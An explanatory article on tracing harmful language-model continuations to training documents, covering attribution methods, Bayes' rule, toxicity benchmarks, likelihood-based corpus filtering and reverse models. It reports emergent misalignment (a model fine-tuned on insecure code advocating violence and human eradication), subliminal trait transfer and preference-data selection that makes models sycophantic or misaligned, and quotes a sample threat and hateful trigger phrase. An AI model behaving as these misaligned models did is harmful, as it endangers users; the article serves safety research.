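# Tracing Harmful Language Model Continuations Back to Training Documents

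## What it means to trace a harmful continuation to training documents

A large language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it is given. Developers train it on documents, which total trillions of words for the largest models. When it produces something harmful, such as a threat or a recipe for poison, they want to know which documents led to it. Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much they contributed to a model's behaviour. Other methods help trace the output without measuring contribution, for instance by searching the documents for a matching sentence. These methods answer different questions and their results often disagree. It is easy to confuse them, for example by assuming that a document that matches the output also contributed to it.

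### How a model learns to continue text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens it starts from are the context. From them it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one; the surrounding software draws one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. What accumulates this way is the continuation. Its probability is a product over the steps,

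P(continuation | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the continuation and the upright bar means "given".

Training uses the same predictions. At each point in a training document, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next there. With natural logarithms, p = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and p = 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them), and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

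θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The step makes the model a little more likely to produce that token after that context. The effect extends to contexts that the model represents similarly.

The probability of a harmful continuation depends on the text before it. Suppose that on a neighbourhood forum, one user posts another's home address, the other replies in capitals, and the thread breaks off after the first user's name and a colon. A model might give "I know what time you leave for work" a probability of one in ten thousand as the next line. After a thread in which the same two people arrange to share a lawnmower, it might give that line a probability of one in a hundred million. Neither thread contains a request for a threat, but the model has learned from its training text that quarrels like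 this turn into threats more often than lawnmower arrangements do.

A model can pick up a harmful habit at any stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly the kinds of web and reference text that other developers use. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens from a smaller, selected mix that favours code, mathematics and question answering, and a further stage used long documents to teach the models to handle longer contexts. Post-training then shaped the assistant with example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and is rewarded when it succeeds. The stages overlap, since the mid-training mix already included instructions and worked reasoning. Habits learned during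 reinforcement learning are also harder to trace to a document, because the model learns there largely from text it generated itself.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave across many subjects outside those examples, in ways that a general loss of competence does not explain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* how Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. The model began to suggest violence as a way to make quick cash and to advocate human eradication.

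### Text that precedes, contains or causes the harm

If the model writes the threatening line in the forum thread, a training document can be related to that line in three ways. The document may resemble the context that precedes the threat. It may contain the threat or something close to it. It may also be a cause in the sense most people mean, which is that the model would behave differently if the document had been absent from training. All three hold in the simplest case, where the model has memorised the whole thread, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse.

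A training document can resemble the context of a harmful continuation without containing similar harm or having much effect on the model. For example, the context might closely resemble a long thread in which two neighbours fight over a fence, with insults and addresses, until a moderator closes it. But the thread contains no threat, and if the corpus has forty thousand similar quarrels, a model trained without this one would behave much the same.

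A legal advice page might quote "I know what time you leave for work" as an example of a message that may amount to harassment. The page would contain the output word for word, but training on it would teach a model to write that sentence after a paragraph of legal explanation. A model trained without the page might threaten people on forums just as often.

Finally, a post-training file might contain only cheerful role-play exercises that train the model to keep up whatever voice a scene has set. If someone retrained the model without this file, and the new model answered the forum thread as a polite assistant instead of continuing it, the file would be one of the causes of the harmful continuation. A search for quarrels or threats would not have found the file, because it contains neither. The insecure code in the emergent misalignment experiment is a real example of the same pattern.

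*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports or matches the output, and contributive if it influenced the model to produce the output. The paper's simplest corroborative test checks whether the output occurs word for word in the source. That test doesn't involve the model, so a corroborative source need not have been in the training data. The contributive test requires comparing the model with one that did not learn from the source. Neither test measures whether the source resembles the context.

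There is good evidence that text containing a statement is not always the text that causes a model to produce it, though this evidence concerns facts and not harms. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used several methods to search 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts for those relevant to each of 5,415 facts. The models had trained on a separate corpus of web text. BM25, an old keyword-ranking formula, was better at finding sentences that state the fact. A gradient-based method was better at finding sentences that influenced the model. When the finished 8-billion-parameter model was given one more training step on a sentence this method retrieved, the probability of the right answer rose further than with a sentence from BM25. Many of the influential passages the researchers examined did not state the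 fact, but strengthened patterns the model had learned about what sort of answer such a question takes, or about common names. The gap between the methods narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so it may be smaller in today's largest models, but these results don't establish that it has closed or that it behaves the same way for threats.

Each relation needs its own method. Backward inference works out which contexts probably came before a given text, either by Bayes' rule (the formula for reversing a conditional probability) or with a model trained to do it. The likely contexts it describes may not match any actual document. Corpus search looks for the output, or pieces of it, in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats such a search as a test for rote memorisation and classes one well-known search system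 as a retrieval tool more than an attribution method. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model copied it.

To find which documents caused a continuation, researchers usually use gradients to estimate how much each document changed the model. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, and the influential training text was a clumsy English–Chinese account of a pop singer's career. No search for matching text would have found that account. Its influence is plausible because it has parallel sentences in the two languages, but this is still an estimate. Researchers check such estimates with a retraining test, in which they change the traced documents, train again, and see whether the behaviour changes more than it does after a random change of the same size. The test is worth running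 because high-scoring documents may account for little of the behaviour. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing the tenth of documents with the highest scores cut a small model's toxicity by at most 10%.

Even "without the document" needs care. Write f for the behaviour, say the share of forum replies that contain a threat. Matlin and colleagues separate these quantities, for a document z:

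- removing it: f(θ without z) − f(θ), over the randomness of training;
- reweighting it: the rate at which f changes as z gets slightly more weight;
- replacing the whole mixture w of training data with another, w′: f(θ trained on w′) − f(θ trained on w).

An estimate of one of these does not provide an estimate of another, and adding up document scores does not give the effect of a group. For example, removing any one of the forty thousand fence quarrels changes nothing. If all of them were removed, the model might hardly threaten anyone, or it might rely on crime fiction instead and threaten just as much.

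### Harmful abilities and harmful tendencies

Explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen and threatening a forum user are different kinds of harm, and tracing them requires different work. The explanation depends on an ability that the model gains by absorbing particular technical facts, which appear in a limited body of papers and manuals that a filter can recognise by subject. O'Brien and colleagues filtered such text out of a pretraining corpus and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Barez and colleagues report that the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and that it was difficult to restore even through adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training by someone who wants the ability back. When a harm depends on an ability, the documents that contain the harm are therefore a sensible place to start looking for its causes.

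Threats need no rare information, so any model that can write dialogue can write one. A corpus with every threat removed would lose its crime novels and court reports, along with much of its history. Researchers therefore have to trace the model's tendency to threaten, which is how often and after which contexts it does so when it could have written something else. They measure this tendency as a rate. Domingues and colleagues sample ten replies to each open-ended prompt, calculate the share of coherent replies that show a given bad behaviour, and compare it with the same model's share before fine-tuning. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also fine-tune a control model on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effect of the bad answers from that of the prompts.

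A tendency can come from documents on any subject. Barez and colleagues describe "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's hidden bias by training on its output, even when that output is only sequences of numbers. A keyword search would not find such data. They also describe work by Chen and colleagues, who found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues could flag training samples likely to induce a trait by measuring how far the samples' activations point along its direction. This method seems better suited to tendencies than a subject filter, because it measures a sample's effect inside the model.

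A model that gives out weapon instructions on request has both the facts and the readiness to share them, and training it to refuse changes only the readiness. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that "unlearning" after training may suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. Anyone tracing such an output should therefore say whether they are tracing the facts or the readiness to share them.

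### Who has the documents

Tracing a harmful continuation to training documents requires access to those documents, and for the leading models only the developers have it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, names Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) as a source, and sorts most of the rest into broad classes such as "community and general-interest sites". It lists no individual documents or crawled domains. OpenAI also names three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic text, so some of a continuation's origins may lie in another model's output and, through it, in that model's training data.

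California and the European Union require only summaries of training data, which must be "high-level" in California and "sufficiently detailed" in the European Union. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) finds the early disclosures vague. A complete account of the contents would be very useful for tracing, although, as Orr rightly objects, it would not explain why developers chose them.

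Releasing a model's weights, its learned parameters, is not enough to let outsiders trace a harmful continuation to training documents. With the weights, an outsider can compute gradients and inspect activations, but has no training documents to rank. Someone with only paid access to the model is limited to testing contexts and observing the outputs. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 points of disclosure, gave 13 companies an average of 41, down 17 points in a year under stricter criteria, and found training data still opaque. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release weights, scored 32 and 26. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, includes a criterion for whether any third party has direct access to the training data, which corpus search requires.

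Most published experiments therefore use fully open models, such as the OLMo series, whose training data is also public. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the exact training mixes, the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the code, and a 150-billion-token sample for people with less computing power. Pythia, an older family of small models from the research group EleutherAI, is another common choice. Researchers sometimes train the Pythia design from scratch on their own corpus, as in the toxicity experiment above, which used a version with 160 million parameters trained on one billion tokens of web text.

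Even when the training data is open, retraining a large model is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. A retraining test needs at least two more runs, one for the traced documents and one for the random comparison. Researchers therefore mostly run such tests on small models or repeat only the fine-tuning stage, so applying their results to a model like GPT-6 Astra is an extrapolation.

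## Using Bayes' rule to rank documents by what they make likely

A language model gives the probability of a continuation after a context. Tracing a harm requires the reverse, the probability of each context given that the harm followed. Bayes' rule helps show where a harm tends to arise, such as how many of a model's threats follow forum threads, fiction, or printer manuals. A developer who has the log of a single conversation doesn't need it, because they can read what came before the threat.

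### From harm rates to a posterior

Draw a passage at random from a corpus, give it to the model as a context, and check whether the continuation is harmful. There are two ways to write the probability that the passage is of a certain kind and that harm follows it:

P(context and harm) = P(harm | context) × P(context)

P(context and harm) = P(context | harm) × P(harm)

The right-hand sides are equal, so dividing by P(harm) gives Bayes' rule:

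P(context | harm) = P(harm | context) × P(context) / P(harm)

P(context) is the share of contexts that are of this kind. P(harm | context) is the harm rate, meaning how often the model continues such a context harmfully. P(harm) is the base rate, the average of the harm rates weighted by the shares:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm | c) × P(c), summed over every kind of context c

The result, P(context | harm), is the posterior.

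As an invented example, suppose a corpus has only three kinds of document. The last column gives the lift, which is the harm rate divided by the base rate.

| Kind of text | Share of corpus | Harm rate | Harmful continuations per million contexts | Posterior | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 20% | 0.0010 | 200 | 47% | 2.4 |
| Fiction | 5% | 0.0030 | 150 | 35% | 7.1 |
| Documentation | 75% | 0.0001 | 75 | 18% | 0.2 |
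| All | 100% | 0.000425 | 425 | 100% | 1 |

Of a million contexts, 200,000 are forum passages. One in a thousand of those leads to a harmful continuation, so forum passages account for 200 of the 425 harmful continuations, or 47%.

Forums have the highest posterior because they are both common and fairly risky, but fiction has the highest lift. A fiction passage is about seven times as likely as an average passage to lead to harm. Bayes' rule also shows that lift equals the posterior divided by the share (35% divided by 5% for fiction), so lift measures both how much a context raises the chance of harm and how much harm raises the chance of that context.

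For choosing which text to delete, a more useful measure is the harm removed per token. This gives the same order as lift if every document is the same length. But if a forum thread has 1,000 tokens, a manual 2,000 and a novel 50,000, and the model gets one context from each document, forums account for one harmful continuation per million tokens, fiction for 0.06 and documentation for 0.05. A developer who can delete only a fixed number of tokens should therefore start with the forums, even though fiction has three times their lift.

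The posteriors change with the contexts that users supply, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the developer sells the model as a technical assistant, and its contexts are 1% forum text, 4% fiction and 95% documentation. If the harm rates stay the same, a million contexts now lead to 10 harmful continuations after forum text, 120 after fiction and 95 after documentation. The posteriors become 4%, 53% and 42%, so forum text goes from the largest source of harm to the smallest.

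A developer who ranked by the corpus posterior would have deleted the forums, a fifth of the corpus, even though forum contexts precede only 4% of the harm in deployment. Fiction is a quarter the size of the forums and precedes more than half of the harm. Documentation has a lift well below 1, so it is safer than average, but it precedes 42% of the harm because nearly everything the assistant reads is documentation. It makes up three quarters of the corpus, so the developer couldn't delete it all and would have to split the category and look for the few manuals with a high harm rate.

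These percentages are an upper limit on what a filter could achieve only if each kind of harm comes from training text of the same kind, and there is no reason to expect that. The model may have learned from forums to threaten people, and then produce threats in the middle of a story. Deleting the fiction would not change that behavior, but deleting the forums might, which is the opposite of what one would conclude from the deployment posteriors. Bayes' rule identifies the contexts that precede harm, but a retraining test is needed to determine whether the matching documents caused it.

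The formula also works for single documents. If every document has the same chance of being the context, the posterior, the lift and the harm rate P(harm | document) all rank the documents in the same order. A model can compute the probability of any sentence after any document, so this ranking is possible for a whole corpus. It covers only existing documents; sampling new contexts is a separate method. The two studies that follow are early attempts, one to measure harm rates after real text and the other to use such rates to filter a corpus.

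### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often language models continue ordinary web sentences with toxic text. They took the sentences from OpenWebText, about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 to 1 for toxicity (defined as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion). They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens. About 22,000 of them scored as toxic (0.5 or higher) and 77,000 as non-toxic.

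Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The study reports two measures:

- expected maximum toxicity: the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts;
- toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

The models were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL. CTRL takes a code for the kind of text to write, and the researchers ran it once with a code for web text and once with a code for Wikipedia. After toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was between 0.82 and 0.90. After non-toxic prompts, it was between 0.44 (CTRL in Wikipedia mode) and 0.60 (GPT-1).

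It would be easy to conclude that these models answered an innocent sentence with abuse about half the time. They did so at least once in 25 attempts. For GPT-2, with a toxicity probability of 0.48 after non-toxic prompts, the rate p for a single continuation follows from

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48

which gives p ≈ 2.6% if every prompt carries the same risk. The average is higher if some prompts are much riskier than others, and some were. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew a continuation scoring at least 0.9 from every one of the models. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a stock phrase, as in "So, I'm starting to think she's full". There is nothing toxic in those words, but English offers few ways to finish them politely. They are a clear case of text that precedes harm without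 containing it.

The researchers deliberately took as many toxic sentences as mild ones, so the 100,000 sentences are not a representative sample of the web. The benchmark therefore gives estimates of P(harm | context) for its own prompts, but its proportions cannot be used as P(context). The sampling may also explain why the toxicity of a prompt was slightly anti-correlated with that of its original second half (r = −0.08). If a sentence was chosen because some part of it is toxic, and its first half is mild, then its second half must be toxic. In unselected text, the toxicity of the two halves might well be positively correlated.

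Gehman and colleagues then used Perspective to look for the sources of toxic text, and classified as toxic 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training corpus, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities from that corpus. News sites with lower ratings for factual reliability tended to have a larger share of toxic articles (rank correlation −0.35). At least 12% of the news articles they could check in GPT-2's corpus came from sites of low or mixed reliability.

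At least 3% of OpenWebText consisted of pages that people had shared in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined, and these pages were more toxic than the rest. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 pages shared in the quarantined community r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared in the banned r/WhiteRights. These are pages that forum users linked to, mostly news, and not the forum threads themselves. Fiction was worse by this measure. In a sample of 100,000 sentences from the novels on which OpenAI had trained GPT-1, Perspective rated 9.1% as toxic, which may be why GPT-1 was the most toxic of the models. (A rate per sentence isn't directly comparable with a rate per document, though.)

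This part of the study counts documents that contain toxic text, but another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing what causes toxic output. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText, and its toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Further training on the same number of the most toxic documents raised it to 0.77. Training text clearly affects toxicity, but the experiment used about 150,000 documents at once, so it could not show which of them mattered.

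### Filtering a corpus by conditional likelihood

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model to decide which documents to delete. They worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models, and their corpus was 366 gigabytes of web text. The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the whole unfiltered corpus. Theirs had 1.5 billion parameters.
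2. Write trigger phrases, short statements of the views to remove. They wrote four, including "Social justice warriors hate the white race."
3. Take the beginning of each document, add a trigger phrase at the end, and keep the whole within 384 tokens.
4. Compute log P(t | d), the log-probability that the model gives to the trigger t after the document d.
5. Give each document its highest score over all the triggers, and delete it if that score is above a threshold.

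The idea is that a page probably expresses racist views if a racist sentence would be unsurprising after it. Before scoring the pages, the researchers removed any that contained a word from a blocklist of slurs and explicit terms.

A threshold of −4.0 made the final corpus 3.7% smaller than the original. The threshold is presumably an average per token, because a total of −4.0 would mean that the model gave the entire sentence a chance of one in 55, which is hard to believe for any sentence that the page does not contain. An average of −4.0 means a probability of about 2% for each token of the trigger.

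The paper doesn't report how much computation each document takes, but the method allows an estimate. Scoring takes one forward pass (a run of the model without computing gradients) per document and trigger. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a pass over 384 tokens takes about 1.2 trillion operations, and four triggers take about 4.7 trillion. A processor that performs 100 trillion useful operations per second would need about a twentieth of a second for each document. The document's part of the computation is the same for every trigger, so reusing it would cut the total to little more than that of a single pass. Training the scoring model takes more computation than the scoring itself.

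Eleven people at Cohere labelled a sample of documents without any trigger attached. Of the documents that the method proposed to delete, 9.43% were harmful, against 0.66% of those it proposed to keep. Harm was therefore fourteen times as common among the flagged documents, yet 83% of them were harmless. Bayes' rule implies this result when harm is rare, because even a large increase multiplies a small base rate. If the same percentages hold at the final cut of 3.7%, the method would remove only about a third of the harmful documents in the corpus.

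Ngo and colleagues tested whether this was enough to change a model by training models of 355 million parameters on different versions of the corpus. They generated 5,000 continuations from each model, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored them with Perspective. Maximum toxicity was 0.93 for the unfiltered corpus, 0.88 with the blocklist alone, and 0.78 with the blocklist and all four triggers. A model trained first on the blocklist-filtered corpus, then for 30,000 more steps on the likelihood-filtered one, reached 0.80, and those extra steps take much less compute than training a new model from scratch.

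Filtering with only the trigger quoted above gave 0.75, slightly better than filtering with all four, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. A proper retraining test also needs a model trained after deleting a random 3.7%, which the paper does not include. I would not expect random deletion to lower toxicity by a tenth, but the size of the effect is uncertain without that comparison.

The filter reduced general ability only slightly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy was 68.0% for the unfiltered model, 62.2% with the blocklist alone and 67.5% with the blocklist and all the triggers. Strangely, deleting more text on top of the blocklist recovered most of the loss. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that the second filter leaves a better corpus.

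The method failed in several ways that matter for tracing:

- Scoring models of 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the triggers.
- Triggers about sexism and homophobia worked less well than triggers about politics, possibly because the corpus was heavy with news.
- Triggers that a program had optimised to provoke GPT-style models into toxic output found nothing useful. They were gibberish, and gibberish is improbable after any document.
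- A scoring model knows nothing of events after its own training, so it may miss harmful text about them.
- The method reads only the beginning of a page.

With the trigger "Antifa is anti-American.", the filter mistakenly removed an article about Germany's trade surplus, a list of recent comments that opens with a remark about chicken farming, and a newspaper's rules for commenters, which ask people to be civil. The rules are harmless, but on the web such rules often appear directly above an argument. The model's prediction that a partisan slogan might come next was probably correct, and the filter removed the page because of what tends to follow such rules.

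### How later researchers used and corrected this work

RealToxicityPrompts became a standard test and has also supplied prompts for tracing toxicity with influence functions. Its weak point was its reliance on Perspective, which Jigsaw retrained from time to time without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the continuations of 37 models on a public leaderboard, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although none of the models had changed. It is therefore unsafe to compare toxicity figures from different years, including those of Ngo and colleagues, unless someone has scored all the text at the same time.

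That will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool, and released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve a fixed record.

Their review also points out a base-rate problem. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If so, the score s has to be adjusted for the true share of toxic text, q:

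odds that the text is toxic = s / (1 − s) × q / (1 − q)

If 2% of a corpus is toxic, a text with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.18 of being toxic, or a probability of about 16%. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probability is 2%.

Hartmann and colleagues also object that developers often used Perspective both to filter a corpus and to grade the resulting model. The tool wrongly flags a good deal of African-American English and writing about gay and transgender people. Developers who filter with it remove that text, and they can't detect the loss by testing with the same tool. This criticism only partly applies to the experiment by Ngo and colleagues, who evaluated the outcome with Perspective but used trigger scores to choose which documents to delete after applying the blocklist.

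*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) extended both lines of work. Its filtering method separated toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harm without promoting it, such as a news report on a riot or a clinical page about self-harm. A GPT-4o prompt was used to sort 3 million web pages this way. Depending on the corpus, 2.1% to 4.1% were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. In C4 and FineWeb, web corpora already filtered by keyword and quality, topical pages outnumbered toxic ones by about three to one, so a filter that could not tell them apart would remove more topical pages than toxic ones. In Common Crawl, toxic pages were slightly more common than topical ones.

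To test models, Mendu and colleagues built HAVOC, a set of 10,376 passages from those pages, each cut at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely. Six base models (models without assistant training) continued each passage once. The continuations were toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic and 12% when it was not.

It is tempting to put these rates into Bayes' rule. About 4.1% of the pages in Common Crawl are toxic, so the calculation would be

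0.959 × 0.12 / (0.959 × 0.12 + 0.041 × 0.76) ≈ 79%

and it would seem that nearly four fifths of toxic continuations follow harmless text. But the 12% comes from passages cut to be as risky as possible. If the rate after ordinary harmless text were 0.1%, the answer would be 3%. The posterior depends almost entirely on a number that neither HAVOC nor RealToxicityPrompts measures.

The ranking step has improved too. Ngo and colleagues compared raw probabilities, so a trigger phrase that is fairly likely after any page will cause more deletions than a rare one. Dividing by the phrase's base rate would turn the score into a lift. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, rank documents by a lift of this kind, though to find useful training text and not harmful text. They train a small model on general text, make a copy, and fine-tune the copy on a sample of the target text.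 A document's score is

log P(document | fine-tuned copy) − log P(document | original)

Lift is symmetric, so a document that the target text makes more likely should also make the target text more likely. Two models of 150 million parameters scored documents to select training data for a model eight times as large. With books as the target, the larger model did as well as one trained on 25 times as much randomly chosen text. A developer could in principle fine-tune the copy on harmful samples and delete the documents with the highest scores, but that would be a new use of the method, and the book result doesn't guarantee that it would work.

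### Why the score may not match what a model learns

Conditional likelihood measures how probable a continuation is under a model when a document is in its context, not how training on the document changes the model. Putting the newspaper's rules for commenters in the context makes a hostile comment more likely, but training on them mainly teaches a model to write such rules.

Still, the two effects are related. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (2024) compares two scores for a training example. The first is the probability of the desired answer when the example is in the context, and the second is the change in that probability after one training step on the example. The paper connects the two scores mathematically and proposes the first as a less compute-intensive substitute for gradient-based methods. This supports using conditional likelihood to shortlist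 documents. However, the argument concerns examples that demonstrate a task, and a web page rarely demonstrates the trigger phrase.

Another difficulty is that the model that scores the documents is usually not the one that will be trained on them. Ngo and colleagues found small scoring models useless, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues succeeded with one of 150 million parameters. This is probably because Brandfonbrener and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the target text, while Ngo and colleagues relied on theirs to relate a whole page to one sentence without fine-tuning.

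Models can differ in origin and fine-tuning method as well as in size. Subliminal learning, the hidden passing of a trait from one model to another, is most consistent when both derive from the same model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied number sequences written by a model instructed to love a certain animal. They searched for the instruction that made the numbers most probable, which is itself a kind of backward inference, and in 18 of 20 runs the instruction they recovered named the animal. This worked even with data that did not pass the preference on to models fine-tuned in the standard way. When they changed only the fine-tuning method, for example by updating only the model's table of token representations, some of those models did acquire the preference. The data and the starting model were the same, so no score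 computed from those two alone could have predicted both outcomes.

Hu and colleagues also describe a case where one model's scores did carry over to other models. Logit-Linear Selection selects pairs from existing preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) by how well each pair agrees with a prompt describing a trait. Models trained on these subsets became sycophantic or misaligned, even when a different model had done the scoring. A trigger phrase placed after each answer might have missed these subsets, since the trait need not be visible in any single answer.

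Finally, a document that quotes or condemns a harmful statement can score as high as one that endorses it. The claim that a vaccine alters DNA is a very likely next sentence after three paragraphs refuting it, because the writer may be about to quote it again. The refutation also shares vocabulary with the claim, and a model tends to repeat words already in its context. In the labelled sample from Ngo and colleagues, 5.86% of the documents marked for deletion either reported on a sensitive subject or argued against a harmful view, compared with 0.80% of those marked to keep.

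Classifiers that read the whole text make the same mistake. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested them on replies rebutting hateful posts. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies as hateful, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. GPT-4 was also more than three times as likely to wrongly flag a rebuttal of hate or misinformation when it had failed, in a separate question, to recognise that the writer was only mentioning the offensive words. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, but a trigger phrase comes with no such explanation. Newer models probably do better. One remedy, which Ngo and colleagues did not try, would be to score each document twice, once with the trigger and once with a sentence that rejects it, and delete only the documents that make the trigger more likely than the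 rejection.

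## Generating the contexts that tend to come before a harmful text

Ranking documents by conditional likelihood requires a list of candidates. A developer who has one harmful line and doesn't know where such lines arise needs a way to generate likely contexts for it. Scoring every possible context is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ twelve-token contexts. Drawing random passages and keeping those that the model continues with the harmful line is also slow. If one passage in a thousand is a forum quarrel, and one quarrel in ten thousand leads to "I know what time you leave for work", the developer would need to run the model about ten million times to find one such context.

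A reverse language model, which is trained on text in reversed token order to predict earlier tokens from later ones, is much faster. Given the harmful line, it generates a context that could have led to that line, and repeated runs produce contexts roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

### How a reverse language model works

The probability of a text can be built up from either end:

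P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w_T) × P(w_{T−1} | w_T) × … × P(w₁ | w₂, …, w_T)

An ordinary, or forward, model learns the factors in the first line, and a reverse model learns those in the second. If the text ends with the harmful line h, the factors for the tokens before h multiply to P(context | h), which is the posterior. The reverse model therefore samples from the posterior one token at a time, without a list of contexts and without the base rate P(h). The procedure has five steps:

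1. Split each training document into tokens in the normal order, then reverse the order of the tokens. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, warn against reversing the letters or words first, because this can produce different tokens.
2. Train a model on the reversed documents with the usual loss.
3. Split the harmful text into tokens, reverse them, and supply them to the model.
4. Sample a continuation and flip it back into reading order. Repeat this many times, using the model's probabilities as they are, since settings that favour the likeliest tokens would make common contexts look even more common.
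5. Give each sampled context to the forward model and compute P(h | context), to check that the harmful text really is likely there.

The code that afterless published with *reverse-pythia-160m*, a small reverse model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does the third and fourth steps in a few lines. It reverses the order of the tokens in "but I told him, the cheese was the best", generates more tokens from them, and reverses the result.

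An ordinary model can't generate the contexts that tend to come before a text without further training. Yu, Xu and colleagues found in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* that publicly available models could not understand reversed text, but that models trained from scratch on text in both directions understood both equally well.

In theory, text is exactly as predictable backwards as forwards, because the two products above are equal. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes the related argument that the training objective has no built-in direction. In practice, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, found a small but very consistent gap between predicting the next token and predicting the previous one. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, also found that their reverse models learned more slowly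 than matched forward models and finished with a higher loss.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this to computational difficulty. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a forward model can predict the product by multiplying, while a reverse model has to factor it, which is far harder even though the information is the same. This seems more plausible than Yin and colleagues' explanation, which is that the text before a token is more informative, on average, than the text after it. That can't be the whole explanation, because both averages have to add up to the same total for the text.

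A reverse model's samples are therefore only approximately right, and the forward model can correct them. Write R(c | h) for the probability that the reverse model gives to a context c. Each sample then gets the weight

weight(c) = P(c) × P(h | c) / R(c | h)

where both probabilities in the numerator come from the forward model. If the two models agreed perfectly, every weight would equal P(h) and the correction would change nothing. Suppose instead that half of the samples are forum quarrels and half are crime stories, and that the quarrels have three times the weight on average. The corrected shares are 75% and 25%. For long contexts the weights become unreliable, because small disagreements multiply over hundreds of tokens until a few samples outweigh all the others. The correction also changes what the shares describe. The uncorrected samples estimate what precedes h in the reverse model's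 training text, and the corrected ones estimate what precedes it according to the forward model.

### From a small test on toxic statements to LEDOM

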